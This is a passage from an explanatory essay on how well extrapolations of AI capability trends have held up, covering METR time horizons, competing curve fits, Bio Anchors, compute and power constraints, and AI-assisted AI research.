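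His best evidence is a table of important AI capabilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025. A forecaster who extrapolated progress on the skills in the table would have missed these four, even if the extrapolations were accurate.

Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows that a system with limited computing power can learn all these tasks. He thinks AI lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take more computation than has been used so far, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, but no more than 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in between as equally likely. If the total computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 powers of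 ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, then suggests that the true chance is significantly higher because engineers have options that evolution lacked.

This calculation is at least as fragile as a trend line. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same method would give 60%. Erdil makes a good case that trends can miss new abilities, but his alternative doesn't give a dependable date for them.

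### What happens at a given height

Even a correct forecast of the line on a graph may not answer the question people care about. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. It accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but argues that it is hard to know what an AI at a particular height on the graph will be able to do.

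The supplement's example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity can fall along a smooth line, but nobody knows what value corresponds to a given level of skill at chess until researchers build the model and test it. The same is true of any dangerous ability, so a forecaster could predict perplexity perfectly and still not know when that ability will appear.

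The ECI has this problem too. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking of progress in terms of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they concede that it is unclear what a model two such jumps ahead could do.

Most people find METR's measure easier to understand than perplexity, because it is in hours of human work. But its meaning becomes less clear as the tasks get longer. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole job alone. He thinks the question has no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involved working with other people. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can automate.

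### The case for using them

METR's main defence is that a growth rate measured over several orders of magnitude can be reliable even when the individual points are not. Kwa says it makes little difference whether the horizon of GPT-2, released in February 2019, was half a second or three seconds. A line from the lower value to the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, 81 months later, gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, and a line from the higher value gives 6.4 months.

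This defence works for the long-run trend but is much weaker for recent changes of pace. If the horizon really doubled every three months for two years, the same sixfold error at one end would give a measured doubling time of anywhere from 2.3 to 4.4 months. Kwa stands by the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months and advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that errors in the times of the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

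Epoch AI argues that the ECI can track progress long after any single benchmark has saturated. The method doesn't use dates or computing power, yet its scores for the leading models rise in a fairly straight line over time. They also predict METR's horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some correlation is expected because both measures rise with every generation of models, but combining benchmarks does seem to add information, since the typical single benchmark had an R² of only 0.62. The agreement is weaker evidence about real work, because both measures depend mainly on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

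## How have extrapolations of AI progress turned out?

People who extended trends in AI capability have been right that progress would continue, but often wrong about its pace. Forecasts that extended steady trends from long records were too low in 2025 and early 2026, and a published curve that levelled off was also too low. A well-known scenario that assumed accelerating progress predicted too fast a pace. These cases are few, cover only a year or two, and mostly use the same METR data.

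### METR's forecast after a year

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% time horizon. The first version, from March 2025, put it at 212 days, the figure that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, so the trend implied

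1 hour × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours

METR announced an estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 (Blockchain News, *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark*), then lowered it to about 12 hours when it corrected its method in March (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). The growth from one hour to 12 means a doubling about every 97 days, more than twice as fast as the forecast.

METR changed its tasks in January 2026, but this explains only part of the difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the new tasks barely changed the starting point, raising the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 60 minutes. Among the stronger models, GPT-5's estimate rose most, by 55%. If the new tasks raised Claude Opus 4.6's estimate by as much, its estimate on the old tasks would be nearly 8 hours, still more than twice the forecast.

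The next table uses only estimates from the old tasks, which avoids the problem. The forecasts start from 56 minutes in February 2025 and double every 207 days.

| Model | Release | Forecast (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 | 94 | 48–165 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 97 | 138 | 68–281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 137 | 173 | 81–411 |
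| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 140 | 289 | 110–1,268 |

Through 2025, every model beat the forecast, but each model's interval included it, so no single result could have shown a forecaster that the old rate was too slow. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first of these models whose interval, 5 to 66 hours, was entirely above the forecast. Even that result is partly an extrapolation because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less.

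METR had warned in its paper that progress might have sped up in 2024. The horizons of that year's models alone doubled every 143 days, and o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. METR had little confidence in the faster rate because it was based on so few models. METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems that OpenAI later abandoned, and found a doubling time of about 70 days. The table extends each of these rates from a horizon of one hour in February 2025.

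| Basis of the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All leading models since 2019, slow end of the 95% interval | 240 days | 2.7 hours |
| All leading models since 2019, central estimate | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| All leading models since 2019, fast end of the 95% interval | 166 days | 4.2 hours |
| Models from 2024 | 143 days | 5.3 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 days | 31 hours |

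The measured 12 hours falls between the last two rows. Extrapolating from the recent data would have given a better forecast than using the whole record, but the steepest trend in the paper would have given a forecast that was too high by a factor of 2.6. METR had already explained why the SWE-bench rate was probably exaggerated. The people who estimated how long those problems take had underestimated the easiest ones most, which made early models look weaker than they were.

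The 95% interval for the long-run rate proved far too narrow as a forecast range. It accounted for METR's choice of tasks and for luck in individual attempts, but not for changes in the rate. The paper said that most of the uncertainty came from such changes and from doubts about whether the tasks represented real work.

Farmer and Lafond's work on costs suggests how wide a realistic forecast range would have been. In their data, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, and a doubling time of 207 days would correspond to a yearly volatility K of about 0.95. For a forecast made just under a year ahead from six years of data, their formula gives a standard error of a factor of 2.7. METR's forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8, or about 1.3 standard errors, and errors at least that large should occur about one time in five. The comparison is loose because hardly any of their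 technologies improved that fast, but it suggests that a miss of this size is an ordinary risk when extrapolating such rapid growth.

### Older trends tested on newer models

In hindcasts, forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a trend to the time horizons of leading models from 2023 and 2024, then compared it with eight leading models released after February 2025, when the first coding agents appeared. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median model's was 3.6 times as long as predicted.

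If each model had independently been equally likely to land above or below the trend, the chance of all eight landing above it would be 1 in 256. But one lasting increase in the rate of progress would put every later model above the trend, so the eight results are closer to a single observation. Malo and colleagues add that the selection of models and changes in METR's tasks may have affected the result.

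Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard, because OpenAI was about to release o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models are given extra training to work through a problem step by step before answering, and every model that later set a new high score in their data was a reasoning model.

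How large an error looks depends heavily on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A forecast that kept the old rate would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, about a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Converted into time horizons with their formula, the same forecast would have been too low by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.34), or about 3.5, which is almost as large as the error that Malo and colleagues found.

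Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI currently has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. People need such a scale to call a model a big leap or a small step. Existing measures only track things related to capability. A forecast of a particular measure can still be right or wrong, but its accuracy does not show how well people can forecast AI capability in general.

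It was also hard to tell at the time that the rate had changed. Ho and colleagues built a method to detect a doubling of the rate. In simulations, it usually detected one within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Applied to the real data, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under their threshold of 2. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* provided firmer evidence by comparing how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

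### The curve that levelled off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a slowdown at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which implied that growth was already slowing. They report that METR had also tried an S-shaped curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

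A logistic curve is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so the date of that point gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. METR estimated 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. That puts the ceiling at a little over three hours.

Ge and colleagues reached a different date from METR largely because they fitted a curve to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fitted one to their logarithms. Both chose the curve with the smallest total squared error. Suppose a curve gives half the measured value for both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). In minutes, the squared errors are about 7 and 7,500, so the newer model's error counts about a thousand times as much. In logarithms, the two errors are equal, so they count equally in the fit.

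Fitting in minutes therefore makes the curve follow the 2025 models closely, and the first five years of data barely affect it. It also gives the most weight to the least certain estimates. The 95% interval was about 8 minutes wide for GPT-4 and 330 minutes wide for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A forecaster who cares about errors in hours might accept this, but fitting in logarithms is better for judging whether growth is exponential.

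#### Two components

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for a slowdown. In their second model, a system's horizon h is the product of two components:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base component is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and it reflects the model's size and training data. The reasoning component is zero for models without that extra training. Each component follows its own logistic curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

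When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a new component can keep the product growing quickly while an older one slows, as with the stacked S-curves described earlier. Ge and colleagues estimate that the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, soon after o1 appeared, and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On their account, one technology took over from another, and the combined growth looked like one long exponential.

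The model has only two components, so the total levels off once both do. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes progress will stop unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. As with doomsday in von Foerster's equation, the data could affect when the plateau came but not whether it came.

#### How well the curves fitted

The table gives the errors of five curves on the data used to fit them. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, which is easier to interpret because it is in minutes.

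| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, each logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, each a flexible curve (spline) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These figures do not show that logistic growth is more likely, because the curves were fitted in different ways. The single logistic curve ranked first on squared error in minutes, which it was fitted to minimise, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. The model in the last row, which has two exponential components, can reproduce METR's curve exactly if γ₂ is zero, so its best fit cannot be worse than METR's. It scored eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted their two-component models to the results on individual tasks.

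Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they didn't test any of their own models on new data. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous one of their own.

#### The next models

The single logistic curve, which has a ceiling of a little over three hours, failed almost at once. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports that result on the same tasks for a model released five days after the last one in the data. The estimate is well above the ceiling, but its interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, so the model's true horizon could still have been below the ceiling. METR published its first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the preprint, and even the lower end of the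 corrected interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten ranks the curve first in its "Hall Of Fame" of wrongly predicted slowdowns, ahead of the forecasts for solar power and birth rates.

METR's long-run trend predicted Claude Opus 4.6 nearly as badly as the logistic curve did, since it had also implied about three hours. Someone who believes in exponential growth can account for the result by raising the growth rate, but the logistic curve needs both a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues saw both of these shift in the same way with each new forecast of their simulated epidemic.

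The two-component model has not had a fair test. Its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, so it was also much too low in February, but it predicted a plateau only after July. METR's original series can hardly show whether that plateau came. The series ends with models released in April 2026, as Malo and colleagues point out, and it is unreliable above 16 hours, so a shortage of long tasks could look much like a true plateau. METR's November 2026 update still found exponential improvement in some capabilities, which counts against a general plateau.

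Ge and colleagues' paper became more assertive after these results. *Position*, the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, states in its full title that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", whereas the preprint's title asked a question. The abstract repeats that the inflection point in METR's "current data" has already passed. It does not mention any later model, though it now also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

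The preprint's more cautious claim has held up better than its curve. A good fit to past horizons can neither rule out a slowdown nor show that one has begun, for the same reasons that any ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

### Scenarios, surveys and individual forecasts

The clearest example of a forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that increasingly automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, which they later revised to "more like 75%". At 65%, a development forecast to take one year would take about eighteen months. These estimates involve judgement, and the forecasters were grading their own work, but they had little reason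 to exaggerate their error.

*AI 2027* extended a measured rate but also assumed that the rate would rise, which is the kind of forecast Armstrong distrusted. Yet over the same two years, forecasts that assumed no acceleration were too low. METR's long-run trend and the trend from 2023 and 2024 were each too low by a factor of more than three. The rates that proved too high came from *AI 2027* and from a short record on a single benchmark.

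Forecasts based on expert judgement have mostly moved towards faster progress. Sarma and colleagues compare two large surveys of AI researchers, carried out a year apart. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, estimates for general AI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, though some have since moved later.

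Nobody yet knows the right dates, so such revisions can't be counted as errors. But forecasters who had used all the available evidence should revise their dates in either direction about equally often, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they had been reacting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues consider the trend more convincing because it appears across several methods. However, survey respondents, Metaculus users and the people who build models all saw the same AI systems appear, so their forecasts were not independent.

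People who follow the data closely have also been surprised. At the start of 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. On 14 January, a forecaster who now works at METR made predictions for the whole year. About a month later, the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative", according to the forecaster's article *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

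### A small and selective record

Counting these forecasts separately would overstate the evidence. METR's trend, the hindcast by Malo and colleagues, and the curve by Ge and colleagues all use METR's time horizons. The first two were both too low because progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Together, the three forecasts cover roughly one observed change of pace, whereas Farmer and Lafond could pool 53 technologies, most of them with little connection to AI or to each other.

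These forecasts have also been tested only over short periods. METR's was less than a year old when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, and the longest test covers little more than a year. If the horizon kept doubling every 97 days, a forecast based on 207 days would be too low by a factor of about 4 after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. If it went back to doubling every 207 days, the gap would stay at its present size. A year of results is not enough to tell which will happen.

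The starting dates used in these tests make extrapolation look worse than it might on average. Ho and colleagues deliberately began just before reasoning models arrived, and Malo and colleagues split their data at the arrival of coding agents. Testing from every possible starting date, as Farmer and Lafond did in their hindcasts, would be fairer, but the AI data cover too few years for many separate tests.

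A list of famous AI forecasts is likely to contain too many successes, because people forget many of the trends that did not continue. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* compared METR's graph to Moore's law and that the graph helped build support for slowing AI development. The graph would probably have had less influence if the horizons it plots had stopped growing in mid-2025. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell how reliable its methods are.

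Several forecasts on record will help answer this question if someone checks them. The table gives the forecast dates by which AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of one month of human work (167 hours).

| Forecast | Rate assumed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Since 2019 | Mid-2029 |
| METR, 2025 | 2024–2025 | 2027, possibly late 2026 |
| Malo and colleagues, 2026 | Since 2019 | November 2028 |
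| Malo and colleagues, 2026 | Since 2023 | September 2027 |

Forecasts of when the horizon will reach 40 hours, a working week, can be tested sooner. Malo and colleagues' faster trend reaches 40 hours around December 2026 and their slower one in November 2027. *METR Time Horizons* predicts instead that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR would need results from longer tasks than those in Time Horizon 1.1 to settle any of these forecasts, and changing the tasks could shift the measured growth rate again.

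## What drives the AI trends, and what could bend them?

Progress in AI has depended on rapid growth in computing power and on better algorithms. If either input grows more slowly, capability will too, and the slowdown may not be predictable from past capability scores. Ho and colleagues, for example, extended their capability scale to October 2028 and got a time horizon of about 17 weeks, but cautioned that this calculation ignored what had been driving the trend. Shortages of money, power or data could slow the growth of these inputs, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Developers and governments can also change the pace deliberately, as some developers did in 2026.

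### Scaling laws

In its simplest form, a scaling law relates a language model's error to training compute alone:

error = floor + a · C^(−b)

Here C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor, whether the increase takes one year or ten. As with Wright's law, getting a date from the formula requires a separate forecast of the input.

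The best-known scaling law, Chinchilla (Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), relates error to both compute and data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues still treat it as the basic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They note that scaling laws remain largely unpublished for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model's successful attempts.

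### Effective compute

Better algorithms have much the same effect as more compute. If a new training method is twice as efficient, it gets the same performance from half as many operations. Forecasters therefore combine the two inputs into one quantity:

effective compute = A × C

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at some starting date. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold in a year, effective compute grows twelvefold.

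Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect effective compute to METR's 50% time horizon. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from compute. The horizon rose roughly in proportion to C^0.454, which means that ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, then

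growth in log horizon = 0.454 × (growth in log A + growth in log C)

At the growth rates above, the horizon doubles every 7.4 months, close to METR's long-run trend. The table shows what happens if growth in compute slows from fourfold to twofold a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
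| 4× | 3× | 12× | 7.4 months |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 10.2 months |
| 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 14.7 months |
| None | 3× | 3× | 16.7 months |

The second row assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and the third that their progress halves as well.

The same formula doesn't fully account for the faster progress since 2024. A doubling time of four months would require effective compute to grow nearly a hundredfold a year. Even with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of five months. Either the inputs grew faster than these estimates or each increase had a larger effect than it did in the two families. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because companies have disclosed little about the compute behind recent models.

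### Why steady progress needs more research

Moore's law held for decades only because the semiconductor industry kept putting more research into it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A graph of transistor counts showed a straight line throughout, so a forecaster who looked only at the graph could not have known how much the trend depended on hiring more researchers.

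*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. It adds that progress can still accelerate if more people work in parallel and share their results, as long as these gains outweigh the growing difficulty.

Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of this effect for AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to A^(−β) · E^λ. As algorithms improve, A^(−β) falls, so growth slows unless E rises. For growth to stay constant, the two effects must cancel:

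growth in log A = (λ/β) × growth in log E

Algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute. If all compute grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast (third row of the table).

This model assumes that progress is limited by compute, not by the number of researchers. That is plausible, since by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues added the number of researchers to the model and assumed it would keep growing, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

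The evidence is limited, however. Compute and the horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so we cannot tell from their history what would happen if one slowed. Moore's and Wright's laws are hard to tell apart for the same reason. The comparison within model families is a better test, but it covers only two families and provides no evidence about the link between experiments and algorithms.

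### Bio Anchors

The best-known forecast built from inputs is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AGI and how quickly developers were gaining access to compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the calculation:

1. Start from the most advanced model of the time, GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train.
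2. Estimate the operations needed for an AGI from several biological comparisons ("anchors"), such as the computing power of a human brain or all the computation done by animal brains during evolution.
3. Give each anchor a weight and combine them.
4. Project spending on compute, its price and the efficiency of algorithms until effective compute reaches the requirement.

Estimating a training requirement from a brain's computing power takes further assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra assumed a model with about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. She estimated that training the larger model would take H × 10³⁰ operations, where H is roughly the number of seconds before the model learns whether an action worked. H is about one second for a slot machine but might be ten years for founding a company, which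 would raise the requirement more than a hundred-million-fold.

The report put the median date for AGI in the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then compared Davidson's model with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update*, and Scott Alexander used that comparison in his review on Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra's worst error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the later estimate was 200%. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly. Alexander thinks the study was misleading because image recognition was by then an easy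 problem, with much less room for improvement than frontier AI.

By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, their underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. *Takeoff speeds update* gives a wider gap, with growth of about 2.5-fold expected and 12-fold observed.

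A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose an AGI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level takes 22 years, but at 10.7-fold it takes 12. A tenfold mistake in the requirement would move the date by less than two years at either rate. Larger mistakes about H could still move it by a decade or more, though Alexander argues that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out.

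With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander takes this as support for the method because it matches many current forecasts. But nobody has built an AGI by the usual definitions, so the model has so far been tested only against people's opinions.

Cotra had acknowledged these weaknesses. She wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and when she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had concentrated on the framework and the numbers were still changing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised the model for treating such inputs as fixed values rather than ranges. Using ranges would have widened the forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by what is now a typical median date for its arrival.

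A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have limited how early a date could seem reasonable. If so, Cotra might have offset a higher estimate of algorithmic progress by changing another input. Alexander replies that little research on this existed in 2020, so Cotra had few other figures to choose from. The commenter's explanation is hard to rule out, because a model with many uncertain inputs can support a wide range of dates.

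A model of causes still relies on extrapolation. Bio Anchors extended trends in spending, prices and algorithms, and then needed an estimate of how much effective compute would be enough. METR's simpler trend line needed none of these assumptions, though it also underestimated the pace of progress. But when a forecast models the inputs, a reviewer can later find the faulty one and replace it. Forecasters can also use such a model to estimate what would happen if an input changed, which Sarma and colleagues say would make forecasts more useful to policymakers. They recommend that independent researchers stress-test these models.

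### What could slow the inputs

Spending is one limit, because it cannot grow much faster than the economy forever. If an industry spent $100 billion a year on compute and doubled its budget every year, it would be spending $30 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the United States, after a little over eight years. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending. Their budgets therefore depend on what investors expect AI to earn later.

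Alexander guesses that a loss of investor confidence would delay progress by only a year or two, because a rich company such as Google could buy its rivals' data centres cheaply. Another commenter on his review objects that nobody would build new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop rising and the growth rate would fall every year. If the world had 100 units of compute and kept adding 100 a year, the total would grow by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third.

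Electricity could become scarce sooner. Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If each year developers want four times as much compute and chips do 40% more computing per watt, a one-gigawatt site would have to grow to about 23 gigawatts in three years. Developers can spread the work over several sites, but they still need the power, and many communities don't want data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth in three years.

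Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. A memory shortage would hold back AI computing even if factories could make enough processors, and new memory factories take years to build. But AI hardware growth showed little sign of a general slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing capacity of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. One supplier's results for one quarter are weak evidence about the whole industry, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

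Companies can quickly raise spending on one kind of training while it is still small, but not for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, AI companies said in early 2025 that they could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate. If that expansion explains part of the recent acceleration, that part may be temporary.

Researchers disagree about whether data will run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad training text helps only once, but companies can keep producing material for later stages of training, possibly with help from AI systems. Other research finds that better algorithms mainly let developers get more from the data they have, which would make a shortage less likely.

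Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, which imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In their forecast, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the trend implies, because more of its growth comes after the slowdown begins.

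These delays grow if compute becomes less effective at larger scales, and the two model families gave some evidence that it does. The delay to a one-week horizon would then be seven years instead of two. The forecast also starts from the slow long-run trend, so its dates may be too late given the faster progress since then. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected compute growth to slow at about the same time. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) doubts that anyone can extrapolate horizons for four years, both because compute growth may slow and because AI may begin to speed up research.

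### AI systems that do AI research

AI could accelerate its own development by helping researchers improve algorithms, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 had coding agents that could write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent. At OpenAI, daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes.

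Lines of code and spending measure how much people use AI tools, not how much faster research has become. In surveys, technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain. People often judge their own productivity badly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

AI models' results were less impressive when tested on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that people had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, with each 1% gain taking about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the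 low apples and leaves the rest to people. The record was already heavily optimised, so the models had few easy improvements to find, and the result may understate what they could do on newer problems.

#### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if human staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

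loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log algorithmic efficiency

They estimate the first factor at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both grown roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress becomes self-sustaining when the loop strength exceeds 1, which requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

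To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold benefit at the end. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that benefit is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point, which makes the loop strength about 0.56.

At that strength, one extra ECI point leads to research that adds another 0.56 points, which in turn add another 0.32, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.3 points. Feedback can therefore make progress considerably faster without making it self-sustaining.

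The estimate is fragile because nobody has directly measured how much each point helps research. If the benefit is twofold rather than fourfold, the gain is only about 4% per point. If the benefit is fourfold but all came during the last eight points, the recent gain is 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over more than a year may understate the current value.

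#### Why acceleration might stop

Even self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training has two steps that use equal compute, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Training then needs about half as much compute, but further improvements to that step have almost no effect. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow until researchers improved the other step.

Better algorithms may also depend on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm gives no benefit until developers have enough compute to use it. Automated research could then produce many good ideas without improving capability. A compute shortage would therefore slow training directly and also weaken the feedback from AI research.

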